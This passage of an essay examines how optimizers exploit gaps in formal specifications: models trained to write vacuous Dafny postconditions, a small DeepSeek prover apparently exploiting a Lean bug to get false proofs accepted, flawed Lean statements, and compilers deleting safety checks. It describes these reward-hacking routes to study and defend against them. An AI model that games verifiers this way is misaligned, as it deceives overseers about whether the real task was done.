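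In one example, a program looks for a princess, marked "p", on an n-by-n grid. The reference specification assumes there is a princess and requires the program to return a position on the grid that contains one. The model trained on the verifier alone wrote a specification that required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and n − 1, so a program that always returned the top left corner would satisfy it. The specification from the model trained with the subset reward also covered grids with no princess, for which the program returns (−1, −1).

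As printed, this last specification is not strictly stronger than the reference, though Yan and colleagues present it that way. One of its clauses applies when both coordinates are −1 and the other when neither is, so the specification allows an answer like (−1, 0), which isn't on the grid and which the reference would reject. If the printed version is complete, the few-line specification that the researchers chose to illustrate good quality has a gap that is easy to miss.

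The table gives their results for a single attempt per program. The first number in each cell is the percentage of specifications that verified, and the second is the percentage that were at least as strong as the reference.

| Parameters | After imitation | Verifier reward only | With subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
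| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Training on the verifier alone nearly tripled the smallest model's pass rate but hardly changed the share of strong specifications. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 52 strong specifications for every 100 verified ones after imitation, 34 after training on the verifier alone, and 64 with the subset reward. Training only for passes therefore made a pass a worse sign of quality. This is a Goodhart effect in the milder sense, because the link between proxy and goal weakened but didn't reverse. The share of strong specifications still rose slightly at every model size.

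The researchers also write that this share kept falling during training on the verifier alone. If so, the share must have risen at first and then fallen, much like the gold scores Gao and colleagues measured for learned rewards, unless the table reports checkpoints from before the decline.

The subset reward lowered the pass rate and raised quality at every model size. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it and found that 60 were too weak, 51 couldn't be verified, and only 4 were trivial. The model had mostly stopped writing trivial specifications, but its specifications often still guaranteed less than the reference did.

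These results depend on the reference specifications, which were written by another language model, Claude. The trained models could surpass them, and about 8 percent of programs received a meaningful postcondition that the imitation-trained model had not produced in 128 attempts. But when Claude's specification left something out, the model earned no extra subset reward for adding it.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

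*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaced the reference with a set of wrong answers. For each program, a language model generates some inputs, and the researchers run the program on them to get the true outputs. The model then generates plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. Because the program is deterministic, it could never produce these wrong outputs, and an accurate specification should reject them.

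For example, a program might return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 5, and wrong answers might be 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, a wrong answer might be 99. A model might write a specification that assumes the list isn't empty and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. This specification rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100, which are large enough, and 99, because it places no requirement on empty lists. If the model drops the assumption and also requires the result for a nonempty list to be one of its elements, the specification rejects 3, 14 and 100 but still accepts 99.

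A model earns a reward of 0.05 for producing readable Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of wrong answers that the specification rejects. The first specification above would earn 0.625 and the better one 0.875, assuming both verify.

On this scale alone, the empty postcondition `true`, which verifies and rejects nothing, would still earn 0.50, while a detailed specification that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Even a detailed specification that would reject every wrong answer earns more on average than `true` only if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of verifying. A model that is bad at proofs would therefore learn to write empty specifications.

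For this reason, Huang, Zhang and colleagues give vacuous annotations a reward of zero. They also give zero to any answer that changes the program or contains an assume statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. A well-disguised vacuous annotation, like the "or true" clause in *Re:Form*, might still get past these rules and receive the 0.50 for verifying.

To compare rewards fairly, the researchers started from models that Yan and colleagues had trained by imitation. They trained one copy of each model with their own reward and another with a reward based on the reference specification, then tested both on 232 longer programs from outside the training data. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model follow.

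| | After imitation | Reference-based reward | *SpecRL* reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs verified within eight attempts | 11.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected, one attempt | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| At least as strong as the reference, one attempt | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The reference-based reward raised the pass rate but improved the rejection of wrong answers only slightly, and only in the three smaller models. The *SpecRL* reward improved both at every model size, but even the best model's specifications still rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers.

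The researchers explain the difference with a program that searches a list for an item by name. The reference specification required only that the item be in the list whenever the program reports finding it, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong answers. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a requirement about the first item in the list, and its specification rejected 5. That specification was stronger than the reference and already earned full reward, so strengthening it further would not have increased the reward. The *SpecRL* model's specification covered every position in the list and rejected all 8.

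### Removing one check at a time

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. With the full reward, the model's specifications rejected 22.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 17.8 percent after imitation alone. Without the reward for rejecting wrong answers, they rejected 19.1 percent. As in *Re:Form*, training mainly on the verifier improved quality slightly, but much less than a better reward did.

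Removing the reward for verification had the opposite effect. The model rejected 29.4 percent of wrong answers, far more than any other version, but it verified fewer programs than before reinforcement learning began. A postcondition that is always false would reject every wrong answer along with the right one. Rejecting wrong answers had worked well as a supplement to the verifier, but it became a bad proxy when nothing required the specification to be true.

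The verifier penalizes specifications that are too strong, and the wrong answers penalize those that are too weak. Each check covers the other's main weakness, which seems to be why the combination works better than either alone. But there are only about 12 wrong answers per program, so a specification can reject all of them and still accept other wrong answers.

Every version of the experiment included the rules that give zero to vacuous annotations and assume statements, so their contribution is unknown, even though they are the part of *SpecRL* aimed most directly at gaming. The tests cost only about $250 for some 58,000 wrong answers, so cost is not a reason to leave them out of future experiments.

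Both studies measure how well a specification describes what the program does, which may not be what anyone wanted it to do. If an absolute value function wrongly returns −3 for −3, the most accurate specification describes the bug. Yan and colleagues tried their model on six small programs with hidden assumptions or errors. For one of these, a faulty absolute value function, the model wrote a specification requiring the result to be at least 0, and Dafny rejected the program, as a user would want. In training, though, that specification would have lost the model the reward for verification, while one that fitted the faulty code would have kept it.

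### The missing control

The studies show that a verifier's verdict is a strong enough signal to train on, and that even small models will learn to satisfy it through shortcuts when they can. The shortcuts that Tan and Yan describe came with valid proofs, which supports the claim that a specification is a proxy like any other, at least when it is weak enough. Their result doesn't show that models find gaps in careful specifications, since a human reviewer would have quickly rejected the cowbell postcondition.

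*Re:Form* and *SpecRL* compare rewards under controlled conditions, but in both the model could write its own vacuous specification for any task. A developer who gives an AI system a fixed specification is in a different situation. Tan studied that situation and had a description of the intended task to compare against, but reports no controlled comparison and no count of the loopholes.

Researchers could start by testing every program that Dafny accepted in Tan's original run on the cases that come with the APPS problems. This would show roughly how much of the 58.1 percent came from programs that actually solve the problems. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* mentions Countdown-Code, an environment where researchers can measure a model's reward separately from its success at the true task. None of the three studies tracked both measures during training on a fixed specification.

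The most informative experiment on this question would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same reward scheme and the same amount of training. One copy would get the weak specifications and the other would get repaired versions. Hidden tests would measure how often each copy solved the intended task as training went on. A third copy, rewarded for passing ordinary tests, would show whether requiring proofs leaves less to exploit. All three copies could then try new tasks, some with gaps in their specifications and some without. If the copy trained on weak specifications did as well as the others on the tasks without gaps, and exploited the gaps no more often, the loopholes would only have wasted training time. If it exploited the gaps more often, training would have taught it to exploit weaknesses even in specifications it had never seen.

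## Formal mathematics: flawed statements and flawed checkers

Optimization against formal verification has gone furthest in mathematics, where developers train language models on large sets of theorems written in Lean and reward every proof that Lean accepts. The specification here is the formal statement of a theorem, and the output is its proof. People who want a theorem proved rarely ask for more than a valid proof, so the model has very little to exploit if the statement matches what its author meant and the checker is sound.

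In practice, some formal statements have been easier than the problems they were meant to represent, which is a specification gap. Some checkers have also accepted false proofs.

### How a translation into Lean goes wrong

Translating a problem into Lean can easily change its meaning. For example, Lean gives every division a value and sets 1/0 to 0, so the claim "there is a number x with 1/x = 0", which is false in ordinary mathematics, has a one-line proof with x = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, lists both among the common sources of error, along with forgotten base cases and conditions that ordinary language leaves unstated. Someone who writes "let x and y be two numbers" may mean two different numbers, but Lean allows them to be equal.

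Such an error can make a statement false, vacuous or just easier than it should be. A prover can't legitimately solve a false statement, because no proof exists, but it can easily score a point on a vacuous one. Jason Rute, a researcher who works on AI provers, suspects that false statements outnumber vacuous ones in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 competition problems. If so, correcting the benchmark might raise a good prover's score. Flawed statements therefore don't always inflate benchmark results, but when a prover has solved one, the flaw usually made it easier to prove.

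### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many problems Paul Erdős posed. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean by itself, and people began sharing the proof as the solution to a problem that had been open for 30 years.

Lean users discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean Zulip chat forum. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom then explained that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in print, but that Erdős had asked two versions of it. The harder version is in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appears to have no bearing on it. The easier version is in two fairly obscure problem collections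 from 1997. Its solution is short and at about the level of a mathematics competition, and Bloom would not be surprised if it had appeared in one and entered the training data from there.

Bloom also suggests that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind in 1997 and written it down wrong. He calls this pure speculation, and there is weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have meant to ask the easy question. But if he did miswrite it, the specification gap is nearly three decades older than the proof, and any faithful Lean translation of the printed question would have the same gap.

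The people using Aristotle did more to select the easier version than the system did. Nothing in the discussion suggests that it picked that version to avoid the harder one. Bloom expected that others were already running provers on many Erdős problems, and within days Aristotle had solved number 481, which he also placed at the easy end. A prover run on a long list of problems tends to solve the easiest first, and a problem can be easy because someone misstated it.

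### Contradictory hypotheses

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In each round of reinforcement learning, the larger model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, apart from a bonus early in training for following the planned structure. The smaller model had the same kind of training. The larger model solved 88.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on an American undergraduate competition. Earlier provers had solved fewer than ten of the PutnamBench problems.

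Mathematicians soon asked whether all of these problems had been formalized as intended. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had raised concerns that some examples might be misformalized. Rute confirmed that one proof in the paper concerned a miniF2F theorem whose formal statement was wrong. According to a later post by Rute in Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), the revised paper gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, in which the model exploited an inconsistency in the hypotheses. The inconsistency made the theorem vacuously true, so the model could prove it without doing any combinatorics.

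It is hard to tell from such a proof whether the model was looking for a flaw, because deriving a contradiction from a set of assumptions is one of the most common techniques in mathematics. DeepSeek's published proofs use it constantly to dismiss cases that can't occur, and a prover that tries it on every problem will sooner or later try it on one whose hypotheses are inconsistent. The resulting proof earns the same reward as a proof of a sound problem. A better sign that training had taught a model to hunt for flaws would be a growing share of attempts that test the hypotheses for contradictions, including on sound problems, where there are none to find. DeepSeek has not published evidence of this kind.

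Flawed statements did little to inflate the larger model's PutnamBench score. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, rechecked the 49 proofs with a stricter tool, and all of them passed. He also compared the formal statements with informal proofs and found slight errors in two statements that made them much easier than they should have been. After he corrected them, DeepSeek's total fell to 47. It took an expert a month to establish this.

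### Nine results from 353 statements

In 2026 a research team ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of unsolved problems formalized in Lean, and the agent resolved 9 of them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these 9 results span 7 problems, because some statements in the library are single parts of a problem and others are variants of differing strength. They count 4 of those problems as unambiguously resolved.

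| Erdős problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself |
| 26 | The problem itself, by disproving a weaker claim, which is a stronger result |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the word "density" in one part |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

The answer to one part of Problem 741 depends on which kind of density Erdős meant, and a prover cannot determine that. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set, as N grows. For some sets this share never settles, so mathematicians also define an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest such level. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open.

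The agent attempted every statement in the library, so it could not seek out ambiguous or partial ones. But its successes were not a random sample of the library. Suppose, hypothetically, that 18 of the 353 statements contain an error that makes them easy, and that a prover solves half of these but only 1 percent of the other 335. It will solve about 9 flawed statements and 3 sound ones. About three quarters of its successes would then be proofs of flawed statements, even though 95 percent of the library is sound and the prover attempts every statement.

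This is a Goodhart effect from selection alone. When Lean accepts a proof of a statement in the library, that is normally good evidence that someone has solved the intended problem. The evidence is much weaker when most of the statements are beyond the prover and we look only at the few it solves. The actual results were much better than the invented ones, since the agent's doubtful successes were mostly real theorems about something narrower than the headline problem. Still, a count of nine solved Erdős problems would be more than double the number that Adamczewski and Bloom accept without qualification.

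### Proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek's smaller model failed in a different way, and training is a more plausible explanation for this failure. Ren and colleagues reported as an "unexpected finding" that the model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger model could not, raising the total from 49 to 62. They noticed that its proofs often used an unusual construction involving the sizes of sets, which the larger model's proofs did not use, and described this under the heading of skill discovery.

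The day after the release, a reader tried to follow the two example proofs in the paper's appendix and saw that they didn't prove anything. Both relied on a command that asks Lean to suggest a next step. When the command finds nothing that works, it leaves a placeholder, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Over the next two days, participants on Lean Zulip worked out that in the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, this command could suppress the warnings when combined with a construction like the one the model favored. Lean then never passed the theorem to its kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs. DeepSeek's software apparently treated the absence of errors or warnings as success.

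Participants argued about what to call this. Patrick Massot objected that it was not a soundness bug, because that term means an error in the kernel and the proofs never reached the kernel. The distinction matters a lot for Lean's reputation, but it made no difference to the model's training, because the reward came from DeepSeek's whole checking pipeline, which accepted false proofs.

They also disagreed about whether the model had learned to exploit the bug. Rute immediately suspected that it had, then apologized for being too sensationalist. Thomas Zhu at first attributed much of the overlap to coincidence, but changed his mind when his tests showed that the odd construction, which the model had introduced "completely out of the blue", helped trigger the bug. He concluded that the paper's skill discovery was real in a sense, but was more like "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in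 the proving environment". A developer of DeepSeek's previous prover added that he had never seen that model use the command.

The main counterevidence is that the trick was rare. Rute remarked that the command could have solved everything, but users who rechecked the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released found only one that was invalid. One participant suggested that training had stopped before the trick could displace valid proofs. The invalid proof may even have come from the larger model, since the revised paper lists one fewer solved problem for that model in the same category.

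Most likely, the smaller model found the combination by chance and training then reinforced it because it earned a reward. According to Lean Zulip users, DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised paper that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It is not clear from their discussion how many of the 13 were false. DeepSeek has not reported how often the trick appeared as training went on, which would show directly whether the reward had made it more common.

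People monitoring such training can't detect a loophole from the pass rate alone, but here there was a warning in which problems each model solved. A model roughly a hundredth the size of another in the same family solved 13 problems that the larger one couldn't. The developers investigated the anomaly and found the construction responsible, but mistook it for legitimate mathematics.

The bug was easy to avoid. Lean's developers had already fixed it in newer versions, and Rute notes that Lean's standard command for listing a theorem's axioms would have exposed the false proofs by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. One commenter on his list recommended that laboratories use the safest checker available during training, even if it is slower, because a model is much harder to repair after it has spent much of its training on an exploit.

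### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture appeared that relied on an error in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type, which was a soundness bug even in Massot's strict sense.

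The disproof's author reportedly knew about the bug and used it, tongue in cheek, to publicize his company, which relies on a rival proof checker that has itself been the subject of a correctness proof. No model had gamed its training to produce the disproof. People who reviewed it could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude, Anthropic's language model. When someone wrote out its central, malformed definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejected the definition before it reached the kernel.

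The episode weakens one argument for proof, which is that kernel bugs are too rare to be a practical means of attack, as Amrollahi and colleagues treated them. The Collatz bug was in the one component that every Lean proof depends on, and a person found it and used it to produce a convincing-looking headline. OpenAI has reported further soundness bugs to Lean's developers. It is unclear whether people searched for all of these bugs or a model in training found some of them first. If a model did, kernel bugs would be a practical problem for training as well as a theoretical one.

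### FrontierMath Erdős

The best evidence that proof can withstand a strong optimizer comes from FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark built with these failures in mind. It consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his site as the hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system resolves a conjecture by proving it or its negation in Lean.

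Adamczewski and Bloom took more care than usual with the statements. They generated 18 automatically, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. The other 50 come from the Formal Conjectures library. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented the original. Where Erdős's question was not well posed, Bloom picked a single question that captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The list includes problem 138 in this form, whereas the earlier agent had proved only a variant.

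Proofs go through Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Like the strict procedure that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, it works in isolation and compares each submission with a trusted statement. It accepts a submission only under three conditions:

1. The submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and every definition that the statement depends on is identical too. A system therefore can't prove a similar-looking theorem or redefine a term to make the theorem trivial.
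2. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. This rules out proofs that assume their own conclusion, and also the placeholders in DeepSeek's invalid proofs.
3. The whole proof passes through the kernel again from the beginning, whatever happened when the system compiled it. A theorem that never reached the kernel the first time, like DeepSeek's, would fail here.

The AI system works in a separate container, so tampering with its own copy of Lean achieves nothing. But a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof could still cause Lean to accept a false proof.

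Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to 5, using more than $220,000 of computing. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never resolved.

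The failed attempts are better evidence about loopholes than the successful ones. Systems are allowed to prove a statement's negation, so a statement that was accidentally false or had contradictory hypotheses would be easy to resolve. The four weaker models had full access to a computer and every reason to exploit such flaws, but all 272 of their attempts failed. Flaws of the kind that spoiled earlier benchmarks are therefore probably rare in this one. It could still contain a subtler error that makes a famous problem easier to solve, though still difficult.

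Two of GPT-6 Astra's five results are disproofs, which deserve extra suspicion because a mistranslated conjecture is often false. The clearest check is whether the counterexample makes sense to a mathematician. Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. For example, the eight subsets of {1, 2, 4} add up to the numbers 0 through 7. Doubling in this way gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are such sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

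That is the question Erdős asked, and Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural. He has written informal explanations of all five solutions, although he and Adamczewski call them placeholders until experts have worked through the proofs. A person who understands the argument and knows the history of the problem can check the statement in a way that Comparator can't.

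No loophole seems to have come to light since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page mentions no withdrawn statements and no proofs found to exploit an error. This is mildly reassuring, but the page tracks solutions and is not based on a search for flaws.

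HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, requires exact formulas and accepts a candidate if it matches a reference value to high precision. A system could pass this check by writing down the digits, so the benchmark also needs a language model to judge whether an answer is a real formula. Requiring a Lean proof prevents that trick and lets researchers pose general claims, which nobody can confirm by calculation. However, a system may find a correct argument and still fail because Lean's library lacks the results it needs, so scores on FrontierMath Erdős may understate mathematical ability.

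### A wager on the next flawed proof

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods publicly bet $256, with the winnings to go to charity, on whether an AI-generated proof would fool experts within a year of the bet's announcement. The affirmative side wins if someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and that people discuss on a forum such as Lean's Zulip, for example because it claims a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on the proof, and its flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

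The bettor on the affirmative side, who has a background in security and formal methods, argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to find tasks with reliable automatic checks for reinforcement learning, and that theorem proving is the best such domain. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and the bettor would find it strange if Lean were the exception. Experience in security also makes the bettor wary of any claim that a system has no holes. For example, attackers have corrupted computer memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, which no proof about the software had taken into account.

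His opponent, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, accepts nearly all of this. He expects more soundness bugs, and he expects capable models to find and use them, but he is betting that people will detect the exploits. He argues that an exploit needs unusual code, which can go in only a limited number of places in Lean. Comparator also reduces a submission to an inert list of definitions and proofs, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways without running any of the submitted code. To escape detection, an exploit that gets past the kernel would have to look normal in every examination, and the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof did not. He worries more about long proofs, because a small exploit could be hard to find among millions of lines.

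The negative side seems the stronger bet for bugs in Lean, at least over a single year. Experts would be suspicious of a surprising result, and 48 hours is a long time for a community that traced DeepSeek's bug in two days without any warning that one existed. But he admits that his analysis barely covers flawed statements. Comparator requires a trusted statement to compare with, and if a new theorem depends on hundreds of unfamiliar definitions written by an AI system, someone has to read them all before there is much reason to trust the statement. An error in those definitions would involve no suspicious code, and even a thorough examination of the proof would only confirm that it is valid. Both bettors want mathematicians to treat each new formal definition as warily as a new axiom.

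## Compilers and controllers that exploited the assumptions in a specification

Software that doesn't learn has also exploited exact specifications. An optimizing compiler searches for a faster or smaller version of a program that still obeys the language's definition. A synthesis tool searches for a controller that satisfies a logical formula. Both have produced results that meet the specification but defeat its purpose, without any intention to cheat.

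### A safety check that a compiler may delete

The standard for the C programming language leaves some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading memory through a null pointer, which points to nothing. Many undefined operations are plain mistakes, but others give different results on different processors. For example, shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on an ARM chip and 1 on an x86 chip. If the standard required one answer, compilers for some chips would have to add a check to every shift, which would slow programs down. The standard instead lets compilers assume that a program never does anything undefined.

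A compiler may therefore replace one program with another if, for every input, either the two give the same result or the original has undefined behavior. In the second case the replacement may do anything, so the correctness requirement is again vacuously true for that input. People also want programs to be fast and small, so compilers optimize for speed and size as well.

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) shows how a safety check can disappear under this rule. A program is about to write `len` bytes into a buffer, a block of memory that runs from address `buf` to `buf_end`. It first refuses if `buf + len >= buf_end`, because the data wouldn't fit. But a very large sum may not fit into an address, in which case it usually wraps around to a small number and gets past this check. So the programmer adds a second check, which refuses if `buf + len < buf`,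 and this is the one that can disappear. The paper reports similar checks in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

Suppose addresses have 32 bits, so the highest is 4,294,967,295. The buffer is the 100 bytes starting at address 4,294,967,000, and an attacker supplies a length of 400. The sum wraps around to 104, which is below `buf_end`, so it passes the first check. It is also below `buf`, so the second check should stop the write. But the C standard leaves pointer overflow undefined. A compiler may assume that adding a positive length always gives a higher address, conclude that the second check can never detect a problem, and delete it. The program then starts writing 400 bytes into a 100-byte buffer.

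The C standard allows the compiler to remove the check, because the check only matters when the program does something undefined. Compiler writers tend to blame "broken code", and Wang and colleagues concede that, on a strict reading, the programmer made the mistake. But they think it unlikely that anyone who wrote such a check to stop oversized writes wanted the compiler to remove it.

Deletions like this can turn a minor bug into a serious one. Code in the Linux kernel once read through a pointer before testing whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer normally just stops the process, and the test would have caught the unusual cases in which it doesn't. But the compiler gcc treated the earlier read as proof that the pointer was not null, and removed the test. Attackers could then use the bug to gain extra privileges.

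### How common such code is

Wang and colleagues built a tool called Stack to find code that a compiler may discard in this way, which they call unstable code. Stack simplifies each function twice, first without assuming that no undefined behavior occurs and then with that assumption. Code that disappears only the second time is unstable. Stack uses an automatic solver to decide what to remove, by checking whether any input could reach the code or change its result.

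The researchers ran Stack on widely used software from July 2012 to March 2013, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that it found. Stack also gave at least one warning for 3,471 (40 percent) of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in a release of Debian, a version of Linux, though a warning may not be a real bug. The warnings seem fairly reliable where the researchers checked them all. In Kerberos, a system for logging in over a network, all 11 were real bugs. In the Postgres database, only 4 of 68 concerned code that was merely redundant, though the developers had fixed just 9 of the other 64 when the paper came out.

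One of the Postgres bugs shows how hard these assumptions are to keep in mind. A signed 64-bit integer ranges from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so dividing −2⁶³ by −1 overflows. The developers checked for this after the division, expecting the result to wrap around. On common 64-bit processors the division itself crashes, so anyone who could query the database could bring it down. The researchers proposed comparing the number with −2⁶³ before dividing. The developers instead used a check that negates the number and looks at its sign, but negating −2⁶³ is also undefined, so Stack flagged the new check too.

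That check still worked because none of the compilers the researchers tested would delete it. The researchers call such code a time bomb because a later compiler might delete it. All 12 compilers they tested discarded at least one of six typical safety checks. The 2001 version of gcc discarded one, and the 2013 version discarded five.

Programmers can turn off some of the assumptions. One gcc option makes integer overflow wrap around, and another preserves tests for null pointers. These options may slow programs down, and in 2013 none covered shifts or division. More than a decade after Wang's paper, compilers still use the assumptions. LLVM's *Clang 20.1.0 Release Notes* warn that Clang, another major C compiler, now reduces checks of the form `ptr + unsigned_offset < ptr` to "false", which is the same kind of check as the one on the buffer. The option `-fwrapv-pointer` prevents this, but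 in March 2025 LLVM's developers were still working to make Clang apply it to pointers to fields inside larger data structures.

The compiler cases are partial evidence of Goodhart effects. The deletions do raise the compiler's score, because a program with fewer instructions is smaller and usually faster, so they are not just bugs that escaped notice. But a compiler doesn't search widely for whatever the standard fails to forbid. It mostly applies fixed rules that its developers wrote, and those rules remove a lot of code that nobody needs.

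### A secret that stays in memory

An optimization can defeat a program's purpose even when the program has no undefined behavior. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) give an example in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. A function reads a secret key, uses it, and then sets the variable holding it to zero so that an attacker who later gets access to the computer's memory won't find the key there.

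The program never reads the variable again after setting it to zero. Compiler writers call such an assignment a dead store, and a standard optimization removes dead stores to save instructions. The function returns the same result with or without the assignment, and researchers have proved this optimization correct by several methods. So the compiler deletes the assignment and leaves the key in memory.

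The proof is sound, but it covers only what the program computes. D'Silva and colleagues explain the problem in terms of what an observer can see. In their example, one program sets x = 5 and y = x + 1, and another sets x = 3 and y = x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so an observer who sees only the final value of y can't tell them apart, but one who also sees x can. A proof that two programs are equivalent depends on a choice of what counts as an observation, and proofs about compilers usually leave this choice implicit.

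These proofs also use an idealized machine in which a function's local variables vanish when it returns. In a real computer, the values remain until something else overwrites them. The idealized machine also has no timing or power consumption, so a real compiler can be proved correct and still undo a programmer's defense against timing leaks. In one of the paper's examples, both branches of an "if" perform three multiplications so that the running time won't reveal which branch the program took. One branch repeats the same calculation three times, and the compiler reduces it to one. That branch then runs faster, and the running time reveals which branch the program took. The optimizer in the invented payment program described earlier similarly gained speed by giving up leak protection that the specification didn't mention.

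D'Silva and colleagues want proofs to use more detailed models of the machine. This would help, but the missing property can be much harder to check than the proven one. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed this for the removal of dead stores. An algorithm can check whether a removal preserves the program's results in polynomial time, which is reasonably fast even for large programs. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal has created a new leak, and no known algorithm can do so efficiently even for programs with finitely many states. They therefore offer a cautious optimizer that is proven to introduce no new leaks of this kind but may keep some stores it could safely have removed. They also show that several other optimizations are secure whenever they are correct.

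### What programmers can use instead

Turning off all optimization would preserve the erasure, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a roughly fivefold slowdown. C's `volatile` keyword also tells the compiler not to remove accesses to a variable, but they report that programmers often misuse it and that some compilers have implemented it incorrectly.

A more direct remedy is a special function for erasing secrets. Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a page of the GNU C Library manual, describes two such functions, `explicit_bzero` and `memset_explicit`, and guarantees that the compiler won't remove the erasure. The guarantee applies only to the block of memory the programmer names, so a copy of the key elsewhere may survive.

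The 2023 edition of the C standard includes `memset_explicit`, but the C committee had trouble specifying what the function does. The binding text states that its purpose is to make sensitive information in an object "inaccessible". Only a footnote adds that the program should always perform the write to memory, regardless of optimizations. On a mailing list archived by Openwall, a security project, Jens Gustedt reported that the committee had a long discussion about what it was possible to say. The committee wanted to prevent leaks of all sorts, but the standard has no terms for leftover data in a real machine.

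In the LLVM discussion *Implement `memset_explicit`*, one of the developers writing the function jokingly asks whether a version that waits ten seconds and then switches the computer off would comply with the specification, since that would certainly make the information inaccessible. Someone also complains that the specification's binding sentence has no real meaning and that only the footnote is useful. Compilers are unlikely to switch the computer off, because the human developers who write these functions know what people want from them. A search procedure given only the binding sentence would lack that knowledge.

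Adoption has been gradual. In April 2026 gniibe opened a ticket asking libgcrypt, the cryptographic library of the GnuPG encryption software, to use `memset_explicit`, which the GNU C Library had added in version 2.43. The request is on the wish list, and the library's setup script already looked for `explicit_bzero`. Existing code written without the compiler in mind is a larger problem. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, describes security bugs introduced by correct compilers as hard to find and prevent, partly because the two sides dispute whether they are bugs at all.

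### A controller that wins by breaking its assumption

In the compiler cases, the environment would have broken the assumption whatever the compiler did, for example when an attacker supplied a huge length. A controller can itself make the assumption false by acting on its environment.

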